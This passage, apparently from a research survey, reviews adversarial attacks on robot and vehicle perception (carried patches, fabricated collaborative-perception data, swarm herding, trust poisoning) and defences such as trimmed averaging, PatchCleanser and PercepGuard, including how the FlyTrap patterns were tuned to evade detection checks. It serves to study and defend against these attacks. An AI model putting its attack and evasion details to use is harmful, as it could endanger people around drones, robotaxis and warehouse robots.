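The gate widens as the filter becomes less certain. After about 20 missed frames, or 0.7 seconds, P is about 1 and the gate accepts positions up to 2.5 metres away. An attacker could therefore hide the landmark briefly and then present a false one. The researchers mixed lost and false measurements in one run but didn't test this sequence.

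### How much the drone can still work out

A system is observable if its measurements are sufficient to work out its state, here the drone's position and velocity. Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani wanted a measure of how far an attack degrades observability. In one direction, their definition comes to

score = sum of [1 + a * (1 + t^2)] / sum of [2 + t^2]

where both sums run over the frames in a chosen period and t is the time in seconds since it began. The score is 1 if the camera supplies a position in every frame.

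Over a very short period, t^2 is close to zero. Losing 80 percent of the positions then gives a score of about 0.6, and losing all of them gives about 0.5. But a drone that measures only its velocity can't work out where it started, so a score of 0.5 can mean its position isn't observable. Over longer periods, the lowest possible score falls towards zero. The score is useful for comparing attacks over the same period, but it isn't a general safety limit.

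### The 16 flights

Eleven of the 16 runs, including one without an attack, lost measurements. In five of them, the program decided at random for each frame whether to drop the position. In another five, it made only 200 random decisions over 1,000 frames, so the gaps were longer. The position error is the difference between one drone's intended position relative to the other and the filters' estimate of it.

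| Chance of losing a position | Error, short gaps | Error, long gaps | Total uncertainty, short gaps | Total uncertainty, long gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06 m | – | 41 | – |
| 20% | 0.08 m | 0.06 m | 57 | 88 |
| 40% | 0.09 m | 0.10 m | 75 | 213 |
| 60% | 0.09 m | 0.11 m | 125 | 294 |
| 80% | 0.10 m | 0.12 m | 232 | 586 |
| 95% | 0.62 m | 0.32 m | 1,985 | 3,613 |

Losing 80 percent of the positions hardly mattered, because the camera still supplied five or six a second. With 95 percent lost, it supplied only one or two a second, and the error rose sharply. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference between 0.62 and 0.32 metres may be due to chance.

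The drones also got their velocity data from a motion-capture system, which is more accurate than the onboard sensors most drones rely on. With onboard sensors, the error would probably start to rise at a lower rate of loss.

In four more runs, the researchers added ten false boxes around the landmark, with slightly higher confidence than the real one. Box errors of up to 15, 30, 45 and 75 percent gave position errors of 0.12, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.21 metres. In the 30 percent run, the filter chose a wrong position after about 11 seconds and the formation drifted badly. The extra boxes also lengthened each cycle from 35 to 41 milliseconds. The last run combined a 20 percent chance of loss with five false boxes and had an error of 0.12 metres.

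The total uncertainty in the four runs with false boxes was between 40 and 46, almost the same as without an attack. An alarm based on the filter's uncertainty could therefore detect missing measurements but not false ones.

The experiment used only two drones, so it can't show how an error spreads through a larger team. A real patch might also cause much longer gaps than the random losses did, because misreadings tend to cluster.

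### Pushing a flock by position

A hostile robot can affect a team without deceiving any sensor. *Adversarial Impacts on Autonomous Decentralized Lightweight Swarms* (Wolf, Cooley and Borowczak, 2020) simulates robots that form a guard ring around a target without communicating. Each robot keeps a set distance from the target and moves away from its nearest neighbour, and it can't tell an intruder from a teammate.

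The intruders followed nearly the same rules but moved away only from each other. As they spread out, they herded the guards ahead of them and opened a gap in the ring. Two intruders among eight guards opened 23.5 percent of the ring on average, while eight among 64 opened 7.8 percent. The intruders never opened a gap when the guards' step away from a neighbour was twice their step towards the right distance from the target. The guards had correct information throughout, as did the simulated humanoids that lost to an opponent's odd movements.

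Mallmann-Trenn, Cavorsi and Gil (2020), in *Crowd Vetting*, studied a flock that follows a moving target and shares positions by radio. Each robot's velocity is the sum of a pull towards the target, a push away from each neighbour and a term that matches the neighbours' speeds. The push from one neighbour has the size

push = k / distance

so it grows quickly at close range. With the values from their simulation, a hostile robot 25 centimetres ahead pushes a follower back at 4 metres per second. This cancels the pull of a target 1.33 metres away.

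In the simulation, 13 robots followed a target moving at 2 metres per second. After ten seconds, an attacker took over three of them, and each of the three invented one more robot that existed only in its radio messages. Without a defence, these six could push the flock back until the target escaped. The flock normally trails the target by 67 centimetres and can reliably catch up only from within 1.5 metres. At the robots' top speed of 4.5 metres per second, the strongest possible push would open that gap in

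(1.5 - 0.67) / (4.5 + 2) = 0.13 seconds

though the simulated attackers pushed much more slowly.

A visual attack could exploit the same rule. If the robots in a flock used cameras to locate their neighbours, a pattern that made a robot 2 metres away appear to be 50 centimetres away would make the push four times as strong.

*Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* (Yeke, Pant and colleagues, 2025) presents Raven, a tool that searches for false position reports that disrupt a team of robots. Raven keeps the false values within normal sensor noise and consistent over time. Against two collision-avoidance methods, ORCA and GLAS, a single false report could push robots off course or make them collide. The researchers tested the attacks in two simulators and on real Crazyflie drones. They used fabricated reports rather than misleading a robot's camera, but a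 robot that broadcasts a wrong position by mistake gives its neighbours' software the same kind of input.

### Physical patterns and shared detections

In collaborative perception, vehicles share sensor data or detections to build a common picture, so one car can learn from another about a pedestrian behind a truck. A pattern in front of one camera can therefore introduce an error into the picture that many cars use.

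*Breaking Shared Perception* (Bernardi, 2024) tested physical patches in simulation against teams that use only cameras. The attacker is outside the team and has limited knowledge of its software. The tests included both stationary and moving attacks, which makes them the closest match to a robot carrying a patch towards a connected team. Bernardi reports that a single manipulated input can cause failures across the whole system, but the tests do not establish how often such errors would spread.

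In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) simulated a fixed road marking made from a picture of a car, stretched to look three-dimensional from the height and distance of an approaching car's camera. The marking began to fool the detectors at about 6 to 10 metres, depending on the detector and the car's speed. A deceived car brakes hard and sends emergency messages ten times a second instead of once. Cars up to 300 metres away then brake or change route, although the marking isn't in front of their own cameras.

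The messages also slow the network. In a second simulator, the peak age of the cars' information about each other rose from 170 to 287 milliseconds with 60 vehicles and to 321 milliseconds with 120. Warnings about real accidents would face the same delay. But the researchers simulated perception and communication separately, so they didn't trace the effect of an attack from one deceived car's camera image to its neighbours' braking.

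### Fabricated data

In most research on attacking collaborative perception, the attacker controls a car in the team and changes the data it sends, without using a pattern. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) describes experiments with three real vehicles running Apollo. The attacks worked in real time and could cause collisions and hard braking.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, made much smaller changes. Their attack shifts the detected position of a real car by up to half a metre per frame, rather than inventing or removing a car. The attacker does this by sending altered features from partway through the neural network's processing of a scan. After several frames, the victim's tracking and prediction software may forecast that the car is about to enter the victim's lane.

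In a closed-loop simulation, the victim braked unnecessarily in 75 percent of scenarios. When the attack shifted an approaching car out of the victim's path, it raised the risk of a collision in 40 percent of tests. Existing defences detected fewer than 13 percent of the attacks.

One of those defences, CAD, compares maps of which areas each car has found to be occupied, and raises an alarm if the maps disagree over more than about 2.7 square metres. Shifting a car 4 metres long sideways by half a metre leaves a strip of only

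4 * 0.5 = 2 square metres

on either side. Another defence compares whole feature maps, but the attack changes only about 50 of 140,000 locations. Zhang and colleagues did better by checking each important object separately. They detected 58 to 84 percent of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

An attacker who fabricates data needs control of a car in the team but can choose the false data directly. A robot carrying a pattern has less control over what the victim's software detects. Digital signatures on messages do not stop either attack, because the false data comes from a genuine member.

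### Averaging without the extremes

Robots can check each other's data by comparing it. Suppose four robots estimate the distance to a target. One estimates 2.0 metres, and its neighbours report 1.9, 2.1 and 9.0. The average is 3.75 metres, so a single bad value nearly doubles the result.

Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues describe a trimmed average called W-MSR, which protects against up to F bad robots. Each robot discards the F highest values above its own and the F lowest values below its own, then averages the rest with its own value. If there are fewer than F values on one side, it discards all of those. With F = 1, the robot in the example takes these steps:

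1. The values above 2.0 are 2.1 and 9.0, so it drops 9.0.
2. The only value below 2.0 is 1.9, so it drops that too.
3. It averages 2.0 and 2.1, which gives 2.05 metres.

The robot also discards an honest value, but the result is close to the truth. All the robots repeat the step until they agree. The method works only if the network has enough connections. Otherwise, groups of robots can discard each other's values and settle on different answers.

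Fake robots can make a network seem better connected than it is. In one simulation, an attacker added two fake robots to a team of 12. With the fakes counted, the network appeared able to tolerate one bad robot, but the real network could tolerate none. The robots used F = 1, the setting for one bad robot, and rejected one false value but gradually followed the other away from the target.

Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues used radio signals to find such fakes, because several invented robots transmitting from one device have similar signals. Each robot judges its neighbours over several rounds of messages, then takes a majority vote among those it trusts. In a test with ten honest robots and ten times as many detectable fakes and attackers, voting reduced the rounds needed from 22 to 10. The method would not detect an honest robot with a deceived camera, because that robot's radio signal is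 genuine.

### When honest robots make the same mistake

Trimming assumes that at most F robots are wrong, but one carried pattern could deceive every robot that sees it, especially if they all run the same network. Suppose the true distance is 2.0 metres and a pattern makes three of four robots measure about 6. One deceived robot measures 6.0 and receives 5.9, 6.1 and 2.0 from its neighbours. With F = 1, it drops 6.1 from the values above its own and 2.0, the only correct value, from those below. It then averages the remaining values to get 5.95 metres.

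Voting also protects a team less when its robots tend to make errors together. If each of five robots misreads an object 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 6 percent of the time. That rises to 20 percent, the same as for a single robot, if their errors always coincide.

Real errors would probably fall between these extremes, because the robots have different views. The patches that Hanfeld and colleagues carried by drone produced different false positions depending on where they appeared in the image, so two victims might report different positions. A pattern that hides an object is more dangerous in this respect, because every robot that misses the object gives the same wrong answer. Using different networks or sensors across the team should make shared errors less likely. None of these experiments measured how often one carried pattern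 deceives several robots at once.

### Comparing the team with one robot's own view

Li, Fang and colleagues (2023) proposed ROBOSAC in *Among Us*. A robot first detects objects using only its own view, then repeats the detection with data from a few randomly chosen teammates added. If the two results are similar, it accepts the group. If they differ greatly, it tries another group, and after a set number of failed attempts it relies on its own view alone.

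The number of attempts needed for a 99 percent chance of finding a group without attackers is

N = ln(0.01) / ln(1 - (1 - h)^s)

rounded up, where h is the share of attackers and s is the size of the group. With 20 percent attackers and groups of three, (1 - h)^s is 0.512 and N is 7.

This formula is accurate only if the choices are independent, and in a small team they aren't. With one attacker among five teammates, only one of the five possible groups of four is clean, so the chance of picking it is 20 percent, not the 41 percent given by the formula. Nine attempts should then succeed 87 percent of the time instead of 99 percent. The researchers measured 89 percent.

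In a test on simulated LiDAR data from six vehicles, the attacker added small changes to the features it sent. A car working alone detected objects with an average precision of 63.5 out of 100. This fell to 39.7 when the car used everyone's data, including the attacker's. When the car used the method, with up to seven attempts to find three honest teammates, average precision rose to 77.3, so the car could still benefit from its team.

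However, the researchers assume that an attack changes the results a lot, and small shifts like those of Zhang and colleagues don't. The check also fails if the robot's own view is wrong. If a pattern hides a car from that robot but data from honest teammates reveals it, the two results differ, and the robot may reject those teammates.

Later defences replace this accept-or-reject decision with finer judgements. Wang, Muller and colleagues (2025), in *From Threat to Trust*, introduced LUCIA, which gives less weight to teammates whose features don't match the others'. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) addresses teams in which no vehicle is trustworthy from the start, and *GLST* (2026) addresses several attackers who inject features at once. All three deal with false data from hostile members, not from honest members whose sensors have been deceived.

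### Turning the check against an honest car

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, showed that an attacker can exploit these checks with a physical object. In their TrustFlip attack, a car tows or carries an object that LiDAR detectors recognise as a vehicle from the side but miss from directly behind. Honest cars to the side report a vehicle, but the honest car behind doesn't. The vehicle team's defence then treats the car behind as dishonest and gives its data less weight or ignores it.

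One of the objects is a pair of parallel boards with a gap between them. Laser pulses from behind pass through the gap, while pulses from the side hit a board about the size of a car. The second is an ordinary car with a panel mounted behind it, and the third is a car with a reshaped rear.

The researchers tested four defences on simulated driving data and had white-box access while designing the objects. The table gives the highest rate for each defence among the objects and detection networks they tried.

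| Defence | What counts as success | With an ordinary car | With the attacker's object |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE, which scores trust over time | Victim's trust falls below the limit in a ten-frame run | 13% | 88% |
| MADE, which looks for unusual features | Frame in which another car marks the victim as malicious | 10% | 52% |
| LUCIA | Frame in which the victim gets less than 10% of the weight | 37% | 57% |
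| CAD | Frame with a conflict at the object | Not given | 51% |

The attack lowered average precision by up to 6 points. Removing the victim's data in every frame would lower it by about 5 to 11 points, depending on the network, so the harm depends on how much that car can detect that the others can't.

ROBOSAC mostly resisted the attack, because a disagreement over one object barely changes its comparison of the whole scene. For the same reason, it is likely to miss a small fabricated error. Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off across the defences. Those that react strongly to a single wrong object are easier to turn against an honest car.

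The physical tests covered only the first part of the attack. The researchers built full-size versions of the boards and the panel by hand and scanned them on a closed road with everything stationary. The detector missed both from behind but found both from the side. The researchers did not test a real team of moving cars, so the evidence for the effect on the defences comes from computer tests.

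To fix this, they had each car first run the defence on its own data and mark disputed areas as uncertain. The other cars then ignore those areas when they score that car's trustworthiness. This reduced the highest rate for MATE from 88 to 29 percent. A hostile car could also mark an area as uncertain to avoid a penalty, but the team would then ignore its data there, so it could withhold information but not insert a false object.

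## Defences on the robot under attack

A robot can have defences that don't depend on teammates. These matter because many robots work alone, and comparing data with teammates doesn't help when they all make the same mistake. A robot's makers can train its network to resist misleading patterns, or add software that removes them from the image. The robot can also check the network's output against earlier frames, other sensors or signed messages, and it can move away from the attacker. Researchers have tested some of these defences, mostly on recorded images, in simulators or with patches that no robot carried.

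### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds attacked images to a network's training data. A program repeatedly computes a patch that fools the current network, pastes it into ordinary images and adjusts the network to give the right output despite the patch. All the extra computation happens before the robot starts work, so it doesn't slow the robot's reactions.

In VLAGuard, Yin and Zhang computed patches that draw the attention of the robot-arm model OpenVLA away from the gripper and the object, then trained the model to resist them. Attention here means the weights the model gives to different parts of the image when it chooses a movement. The weights add up to 1, so a patch that attracts more weight leaves less for the rest of the image.

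The training uses two copies of the model. One stays unchanged and receives clean images, while the other receives the same images with a patch. The program adjusts the second copy's vision encoder to reduce four differences between the copies:

- the features of each part of the image
- the attention weights at each step
- the way features in the important parts of the image relate to each other
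- the change in attention from one step to the next

Of the four terms, the one for the attention weights at each step mattered most. When the researchers left it out, the robot failed 87.5 percent of simulated tasks under attack, compared with 25.9 percent with all four.

| Model | Simulated tasks completed, no patch | Simulated tasks completed, with patch | Real tasks completed, with printed patch |
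|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 0% | 23% |
| Earlier training method | 74% | 3% | 41% |
| VLAGuard | 77% | 74% | 67% |

Each figure in the last column comes from 500 trials on a real arm, which completed 72 percent of its tasks with the original model and no patch. The researchers tested the defended model without a patch only in simulation, where the defence barely reduced performance.

The earlier method shows why a defence needs testing against an attacker who knows about it. Training the model on one particular attack cut its failure rate under that attack from 100 to 67 percent. Under Yin and Zhang's attack, the same model failed 97 percent of its tasks because it had mostly learned to resist the patches it was trained on.

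To test their own defence, Yin and Zhang recomputed the patches with access to the defended vision encoder. The failure rate was 25.9 percent with these patches and 24.1 percent with random ones. This small difference could mean that the defence is very strong or that the attack was poorly suited to breaking it. The researchers describe recomputing only their own attack, which works by attracting attention, and the defence's training protects attention. A patch recomputed to change the arm's movements without affecting attention would be a harder test.

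The real arm's model ran on a powerful desktop graphics card. The defence adds no computation, but the trials don't show how it would perform on a small onboard computer.

A moving carrier could also take the patch outside the range used in training, which varied the patch's size by only 15 percent either way. A carrier that starts 1 metre from the camera would leave that range once it came closer than 87 centimetres. The defence probably tolerates more than a 15 percent change in size, because the researchers tried printed patches from 5 to 20 centimetres wide, but no robot carried them.

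### Finding and removing the patch

Other defences change the input image instead of the network. The simplest alter the whole image slightly, for example by compressing it, to try to disrupt the adversarial pattern. Xie and colleagues point out that this doesn't work against patches computed to survive random changes, which include most patches meant for the physical world.

More thorough cleaning takes longer. Xie and colleagues describe a defence for trackers that removes the disturbance in many small steps, each requiring a backward pass through the network. They consider it too slow for a drone, which is more likely to lose the person it is following if the tracker falls behind. Yin and Zhang also consider image cleaning too slow for a robot arm, which has to react continuously.

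*Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) describes a different approach, which adds patches with random patterns to the image to reveal an attack. The randomness presumably makes the patches harder for an attacker to prepare for. The paper reports F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.83 in a test on 147 image sequences in which a detector mistook cars for pedestrians. The F1 score combines the share of attacks a method detects with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect method scores 1.

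### Two rounds of masks

Covering the patch would remove its effect, but the robot doesn't know where the patch is. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, solved this by trying masks all over the image. Their method works with any network that gives an image one label:

1. The program makes 36 copies of the image, covers a different square in each and runs the network on all of them. If all 36 labels agree, it accepts that label.
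2. If they disagree, it examines each minority label in turn. It keeps the mask that produced the label and adds a second mask in each of the 36 positions. If all 36 new outputs match the label, it accepts the label.
3. If no minority label passes, it accepts the majority label.

Suppose a patch makes the network label a photograph of a dog as "cat". The network still labels most of the masked copies "cat", but it labels one "dog", where the mask covers the whole patch, and another "fox", where the mask leaves the patch in view. Because the patch is already covered in the "dog" copy, adding any second mask still gives "dog", so that label passes. In the "fox" copy, one of the second masks covers the patch and changes the label to "dog", so "fox" fails.

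The method comes with a proof. If the network labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks, no patch of the assumed size can cause a wrong answer:

- The first step can't accept a wrong label, because at least one mask covers the whole patch and gives the correct label.
- The second step can't either, because one of the second masks always covers the patch and gives the correct label, which breaks the agreement on a wrong one.
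- The third step can't accept a wrong majority label, because the correct label would then be in the minority and would already have passed the second step.

The proof applies to any pattern at any position, even if the attacker knows the network and the defence. A carrier therefore gains nothing by moving the patch around the image or changing the picture on a screen.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and assumed a square patch covering 2 percent of the image. The defended network labelled 83.9 percent of clean photographs correctly, compared with 84.8 percent without the defence. The guarantee held for 62.1 percent of the photographs, up from 26 percent with the best earlier method. The network may also resist attacks on the other photographs, but this isn't guaranteed. A robot can't tell whether the guarantee covers its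 current camera image, because checking this requires the correct label.

### When the carrier comes too close

The guarantee depends on the patch's size. In an image 224 pixels wide, a patch covering 2 percent is about 32 pixels wide. The method then uses masks 64 pixels wide, placed up to 33 pixels apart, and the widest patch that always fits under one of them is

64 - 33 + 1 = 32 pixels

The illustrative camera from earlier has a focal length of 180 pixels, so a patch 20 centimetres wide appears 32 pixels wide at a distance of 1.13 metres. If the carrier flies to 1 metre, the patch grows to 36 pixels and may no longer fit completely under any mask. In that case the proof no longer applies, although the network may still give the right label.

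The robot's makers could assume a larger patch, but that requires larger masks, which hide more of the scene. The table lists three patch sizes, the share of photographs with a guarantee at each size, and the distance at which the example patch reaches that size.

| Assumed patch width | Share of the image | Closest distance covered | Photographs with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 2% | 1.13 m | 62.1% |
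| 64 pixels | 8% | 0.56 m | 46.1% |
| 112 pixels | 25% | 0.32 m | 20.5% |

Hanfeld and colleagues' drone-carried patches covered 4 to 16 percent of the victim's image, so the 2 percent setting would not have covered them.

A second carrier would also break the guarantee unless the makers had planned for it. To cover two patches, the program needs masks for every pair of positions, and 36 positions make 630 pairs. In a test on 500 photographs, the guarantee held for 63.2 percent of them with one patch covering 2 percent of the image, and for 45.8 percent with two patches covering 1 percent each.

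Even with one patch, the strongest version took 672 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 9 metres. A faster version took 79 milliseconds, but its guarantee covered only 44.3 percent of photographs. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some video frames or using several graphics processors at once. Neither suits a small drone very well, because a robot carrying a patch needs only a short time between checks to mislead the drone, and the drone can't carry several graphics processors.

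PatchCleanser compares labels from a fixed list, but a person-following drone needs a position, a tracker outputs a box and a VLA outputs a movement. These outputs normally differ slightly between masked copies of an image, so exact agreement isn't a usable test. Xie and colleagues knew of no guaranteed defence for the kind of tracker they attacked.

### Objects that move unlike their class

A robot can check whether its detector's output makes sense over time, without altering the image. The bounding boxes of people and cars differ in shape and in how they move through the camera's view. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, uses this difference in a defence called PercepGuard. A second network classifies each object using only its boxes from a series of frames. If the result differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

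On recorded driving data, the defence detected up to 99 percent of patch attacks, with false alarms in at most 5 percent of cases. A 5 percent rate is still high for a car in traffic, because if it applied separately to each of 20 tracked objects, the car would get one false alarm on average.

The detection rate fell to 85.6 percent when the attacker also tried to evade the check. To pass a car off as a person, for example, the patch had to change the label and make the boxes tall and narrow. Man and colleagues then gave the second network the robot's speed and the object's speed relative to it. An object that stays a constant distance ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h can't be a pedestrian, whatever the shape of its box. This raised the detection rate in simulation back to 99 percent.

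PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks that used a monitor or projector on a moving vehicle, including some designed to evade it. This appears to be the closest published test of a defence against a carried pattern, and no one seems to have tested one against a patch carried by another robot. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues simulated pedestrians carrying patterns beside a car but left defences against moving patterns to future work.

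A robot might evade PercepGuard more easily than a car could, because a small drone can hover at head height and move at walking pace, while a car on a road has to keep moving like a car. PercepGuard also can't distinguish objects that move alike. If a patch makes a detector label a "go straight" sign as a stop sign, PercepGuard can't catch the error, because both kinds of sign stand still beside the road.

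PercepGuard is designed to detect wrong labels, so it is poor at detecting wrong positions. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts a vehicle's bounding box slightly so that the victim predicts the wrong path for it. PercepGuard detected the attack in only 4 of 400 scenes. The researchers had more success by checking whether a vehicle could physically move as the boxes implied.

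Similar checks exist for LiDAR. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) predicts where objects should be in the next scan and compares the prediction with what the detector finds. The method detected 98 percent of fake cars created with false laser echoes and ran 41 times a second, which is fast enough for driving. It may work less well against an object carried by a drone, because the object really moves through the scene, while a false echo has to imitate a car's movement.

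*AD$^2$* (2026) extends these checks to end-to-end driving programs, which may have no separate boxes to check. It trains a classifier on images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments, to detect where the views are inconsistent or the scene changes unnaturally. A carried pattern is a real object that should appear in both overlapping views and move smoothly between frames, so it may be harder for this method to detect than interference with one camera.

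### FlyTrap against three checks

An attacker who knows about a check can add it to the computation of the pattern. Instead of reducing only the attack's own loss, the program reduces

total loss = attack loss + w * evasion loss

where the evasion loss is high when the pattern would trigger an alarm, and w sets how much that counts.

Xie and colleagues tried to make their umbrella attack, which draws a drone closer by shrinking the tracker's box, evade two defences. To evade PercepGuard, they made the false box keep the proportions of a standing person. To evade VOGUES, which checks whether a person's body parts are in plausible positions and move naturally, they computed a pattern in which a pose-estimation network would find the same pose as it had just before the umbrella opened.

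The table gives average alarm rates for four tracking networks on recorded video.

| Situation | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tracking, no umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Ordinary umbrella | Not given | 66.3% |
| Original FlyTrap pattern | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Pattern computed to evade the check | 2.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard did far worse here than in its creators' tests against informed attackers. One reason is that the FlyTrap attack doesn't change the label. The tracker is meant to follow a person, so a small box with a person's proportions is consistent with that label. The researchers also used the version of PercepGuard that receives only boxes, and the version with speed data might have done better.

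VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time for the printed umbrella, but even more often for an ordinary one. Stopping the drone at every alarm would therefore make it unusable in the rain. Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) had reported in *VOGUES* that an informed attacker would need changes 30 times as strong as in earlier attacks on trackers, but that is less of an obstacle for an attacker who can print on a whole umbrella. Xie and colleagues had to adapt VOGUES to their trackers and retrain part of it, so their test doesn't measure the original system exactly.

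The third check, VisionGuard, monitors the victim's movement for sudden changes. In a simulated flight, the attack triggered no alarm at any threshold tested, even those at which ordinary tracking set off alarms. The tracker's box shrank gradually, so the drone sped up without a sudden change. This result comes from one attack sequence of about 130 frames, so it is weaker evidence than the results for the other two checks.

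Evading the checks weakened the attack only slightly. Its score on recorded frames fell by about 10 percentage points at most, and on one network it rose. The researchers didn't fly a drone against these adapted patterns.

### Comparing the camera with another sensor

A second kind of sensor can reveal some errors that no check on the camera image would find. In Hanfeld and colleagues' attack, the victim's network detected a person where there was none. A forward-facing distance sensor would have shown empty space there, unless the attacking drone was hovering at that spot. But the extra sensor would have to fit within the victim drone's small payload capacity.

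Other attacks are designed to pass this comparison. Chahe and colleagues aligned their false stop sign with a real sign for this reason, but they didn't test it against LiDAR.

The robot also needs a rule for what to do when its sensors disagree. If the Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian had been set to brake only when a second sensor also detected an obstacle, it would not have braked for the projection, but it might also have failed to brake for a real pedestrian whom the radar missed. The rule would also fail against an attacker who can mislead both sensors.

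### Signed signs and identity signals

Nassi and colleagues proposed digitally signed road signs. Each sign would carry a QR code containing its type, its coordinates and a signature. The authority that puts up the sign creates the signature with a secret key, and cars check it with a public one. An attacker can't create a valid code for a new sign. Copying a code from another street doesn't work either, because the coordinates won't match the car's position.

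A signed code on each road sign would stop a drone that projects a false speed limit. It should also expose a false stop label on a "go straight" sign, since the code would still contain the real type. But the car normally gets its position from GPS, so an attacker who fakes the GPS signal could make a copied code seem valid. A signature doesn't help if a patch hides the sign completely, because the car has no code to read.

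A shared map of signs could fill that gap. The researchers suggested building one from drivers' reports, as navigation apps do, although it would need an internet connection and attackers could send it false reports. They also suggested using LiDAR to reject flat projections, but noted that an attacker could put up a solid sign instead. They did not test these ideas.

In the United States, drones must broadcast a Remote ID radio signal with their identity, position and speed. A robot could use this signal to detect an approaching drone and treat its own camera images with more caution.

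Remote ID is poorly secured. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can replay a genuine drone's signal or broadcast signals for drones that don't exist. Researchers have designed signed versions that also protect the operator's privacy, but the survey found that these designs are far from ready for use. MAVLink, a common protocol for controlling drones, offers optional message signing, but few operators use it.

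Better signatures would solve only part of the problem. They would show who sent a signal, which might deter some attackers. But a hostile drone can switch off its transmitter, and a drone with a genuine identity can still carry an adversarial patch that its signature wouldn't reveal.

### Moving away, slowing down and stopping

A robot can avoid danger without knowing which reading is correct. The system in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares LiDAR scans from nearby vehicles. It marks each possible obstacle, and the space hidden behind it, as occupied. It uses the other scans to remove false obstacles and restore hidden ones, and a controller then steers around whatever remains.

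In the CARLA simulator, the vehicle reached its destination without hitting the obstacle. The method assumes that there is at most one attack at a time and that a laser can reach only one vehicle's sensor. A hostile robot could break the second assumption by using a physical object, because several vehicles can scan it. The researchers do allow for one object that deceives more than one LiDAR.

A robot with only a camera could keep its distance from unfamiliar objects, which could also keep a patch small enough in the camera image to stay within the size that PatchCleanser assumes. The FlyTrap flights are weak evidence that limits on movement help. Xie and colleagues suspect the two drones that crashed into the umbrella lack some of the DJI Mini 4 Pro's checks on the tracker, although the Mini 4 Pro also started much farther away.

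Changing the viewpoint could help too. The umbrella pattern was much weaker when it pointed 30 degrees away from the drone. To reach that angle from 10 metres away, the drone would have to move sideways by

10 * tan(30°) = 5.8 metres

That might work against a poster on a wall, but a person can quickly turn an umbrella. A robot carrying a patch can also follow the victim, although the victim might get a few clean frames by moving faster than the carrier can respond.

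When its readings disagree, a robot can slow down, stop or hand control to a person. Slowing down gives it more frames to recover, and stopping is usually safe for a wheeled robot on private ground. Stopping is less safe on a motorway, and a drone that hovers until someone takes over keeps using its battery. None of these responses seems to have been tested against a pattern carried by another robot.

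These defences also give an attacker new options. Someone who only wants to delay a delivery robot can deliberately trigger its alarm. If a robot backs away from every object within a fixed distance, a hostile robot could herd it without any pattern, as the intruders herded the guard ring in Wolf and colleagues' simulation.

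## What the attacks mean for operators of autonomous fleets

Anyone with a car can drive in front of a robotaxi, and robotaxis are becoming common. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its target for the end of 2026 was 8,000 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The cars operate in 15 US metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*), an average of about 270 in each.

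*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses more detailed figures from California's regulator to show that Waymo completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in the state in September 2026. From July to September, its cars drove 33.3 million miles there, 47.9 percent of them without a passenger. Empty cars put no passengers at risk, but they also have no one aboard who might notice a wrong turn.

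Waymo announced in 2024 that its sixth-generation system would have 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars, and the company also maps its service areas in detail. Tesla's robotaxis rely mainly on cameras, so they have less other data to check against when an attack misleads only the cameras. None of the experiments described so far attacked a robotaxi in commercial service.

### Drones overhead and robots indoors

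Delivery drones are growing from a smaller base. Walmart agreed in November 2026 to add 300 sites served by the drone company Zipline, according to *Walmart Expands Nation's Largest Retail Drone Delivery Operation* (Ohlemeier, 2026). Uber Eats began Zipline deliveries near Houston the same month. The two companies aim to reach a million deliveries a day by the end of 2029, according to *Uber Eats Begins Zipline Drone Deliveries in Houston Area* (EconoTimes, 2026), but that goal is little indication of today's exposure.

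Most small drones navigate by GPS alone when they follow waypoints, according to Sharifi and colleagues, though many also carry cameras. A pattern can't pull such a drone off its route unless the camera affects where it flies, for instance when it avoids obstacles or lands. Height protects it too. Zipline's newer drone hovers roughly 90 metres up and lowers the package on a line. For an illustrative camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pattern on the ground would have to be

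36 * 90 / 1,000 = 3.2 metres

wide to span 36 pixels. A hostile drone could carry a much smaller one up to the victim, and there is no fence in the air to stop it.

Amazon has more than a million warehouse robots, but most move goods, and only a few thousand are arms that handle items or packages, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). The robots that carry shelves navigate largely by floor markers. BTW Media's *Amazon robotics at one million machines* notes that most of the fleet works inside structured facilities, where an outsider's robot would have trouble getting in.

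An attacker could get an adversarial pattern into a warehouse more easily than a robot. Amazon's mobile robots lift whole shelves and take them to workstations, some of which have robotic arms. If someone sent the warehouse a product with an adversarial pattern on its box, Amazon's own robot might deliver it to an arm's camera. The attacker wouldn't need a robot, but couldn't choose which arm received the box or how the box faced the camera. Nobody appears to have tested this attack.

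### One model in thousands of machines

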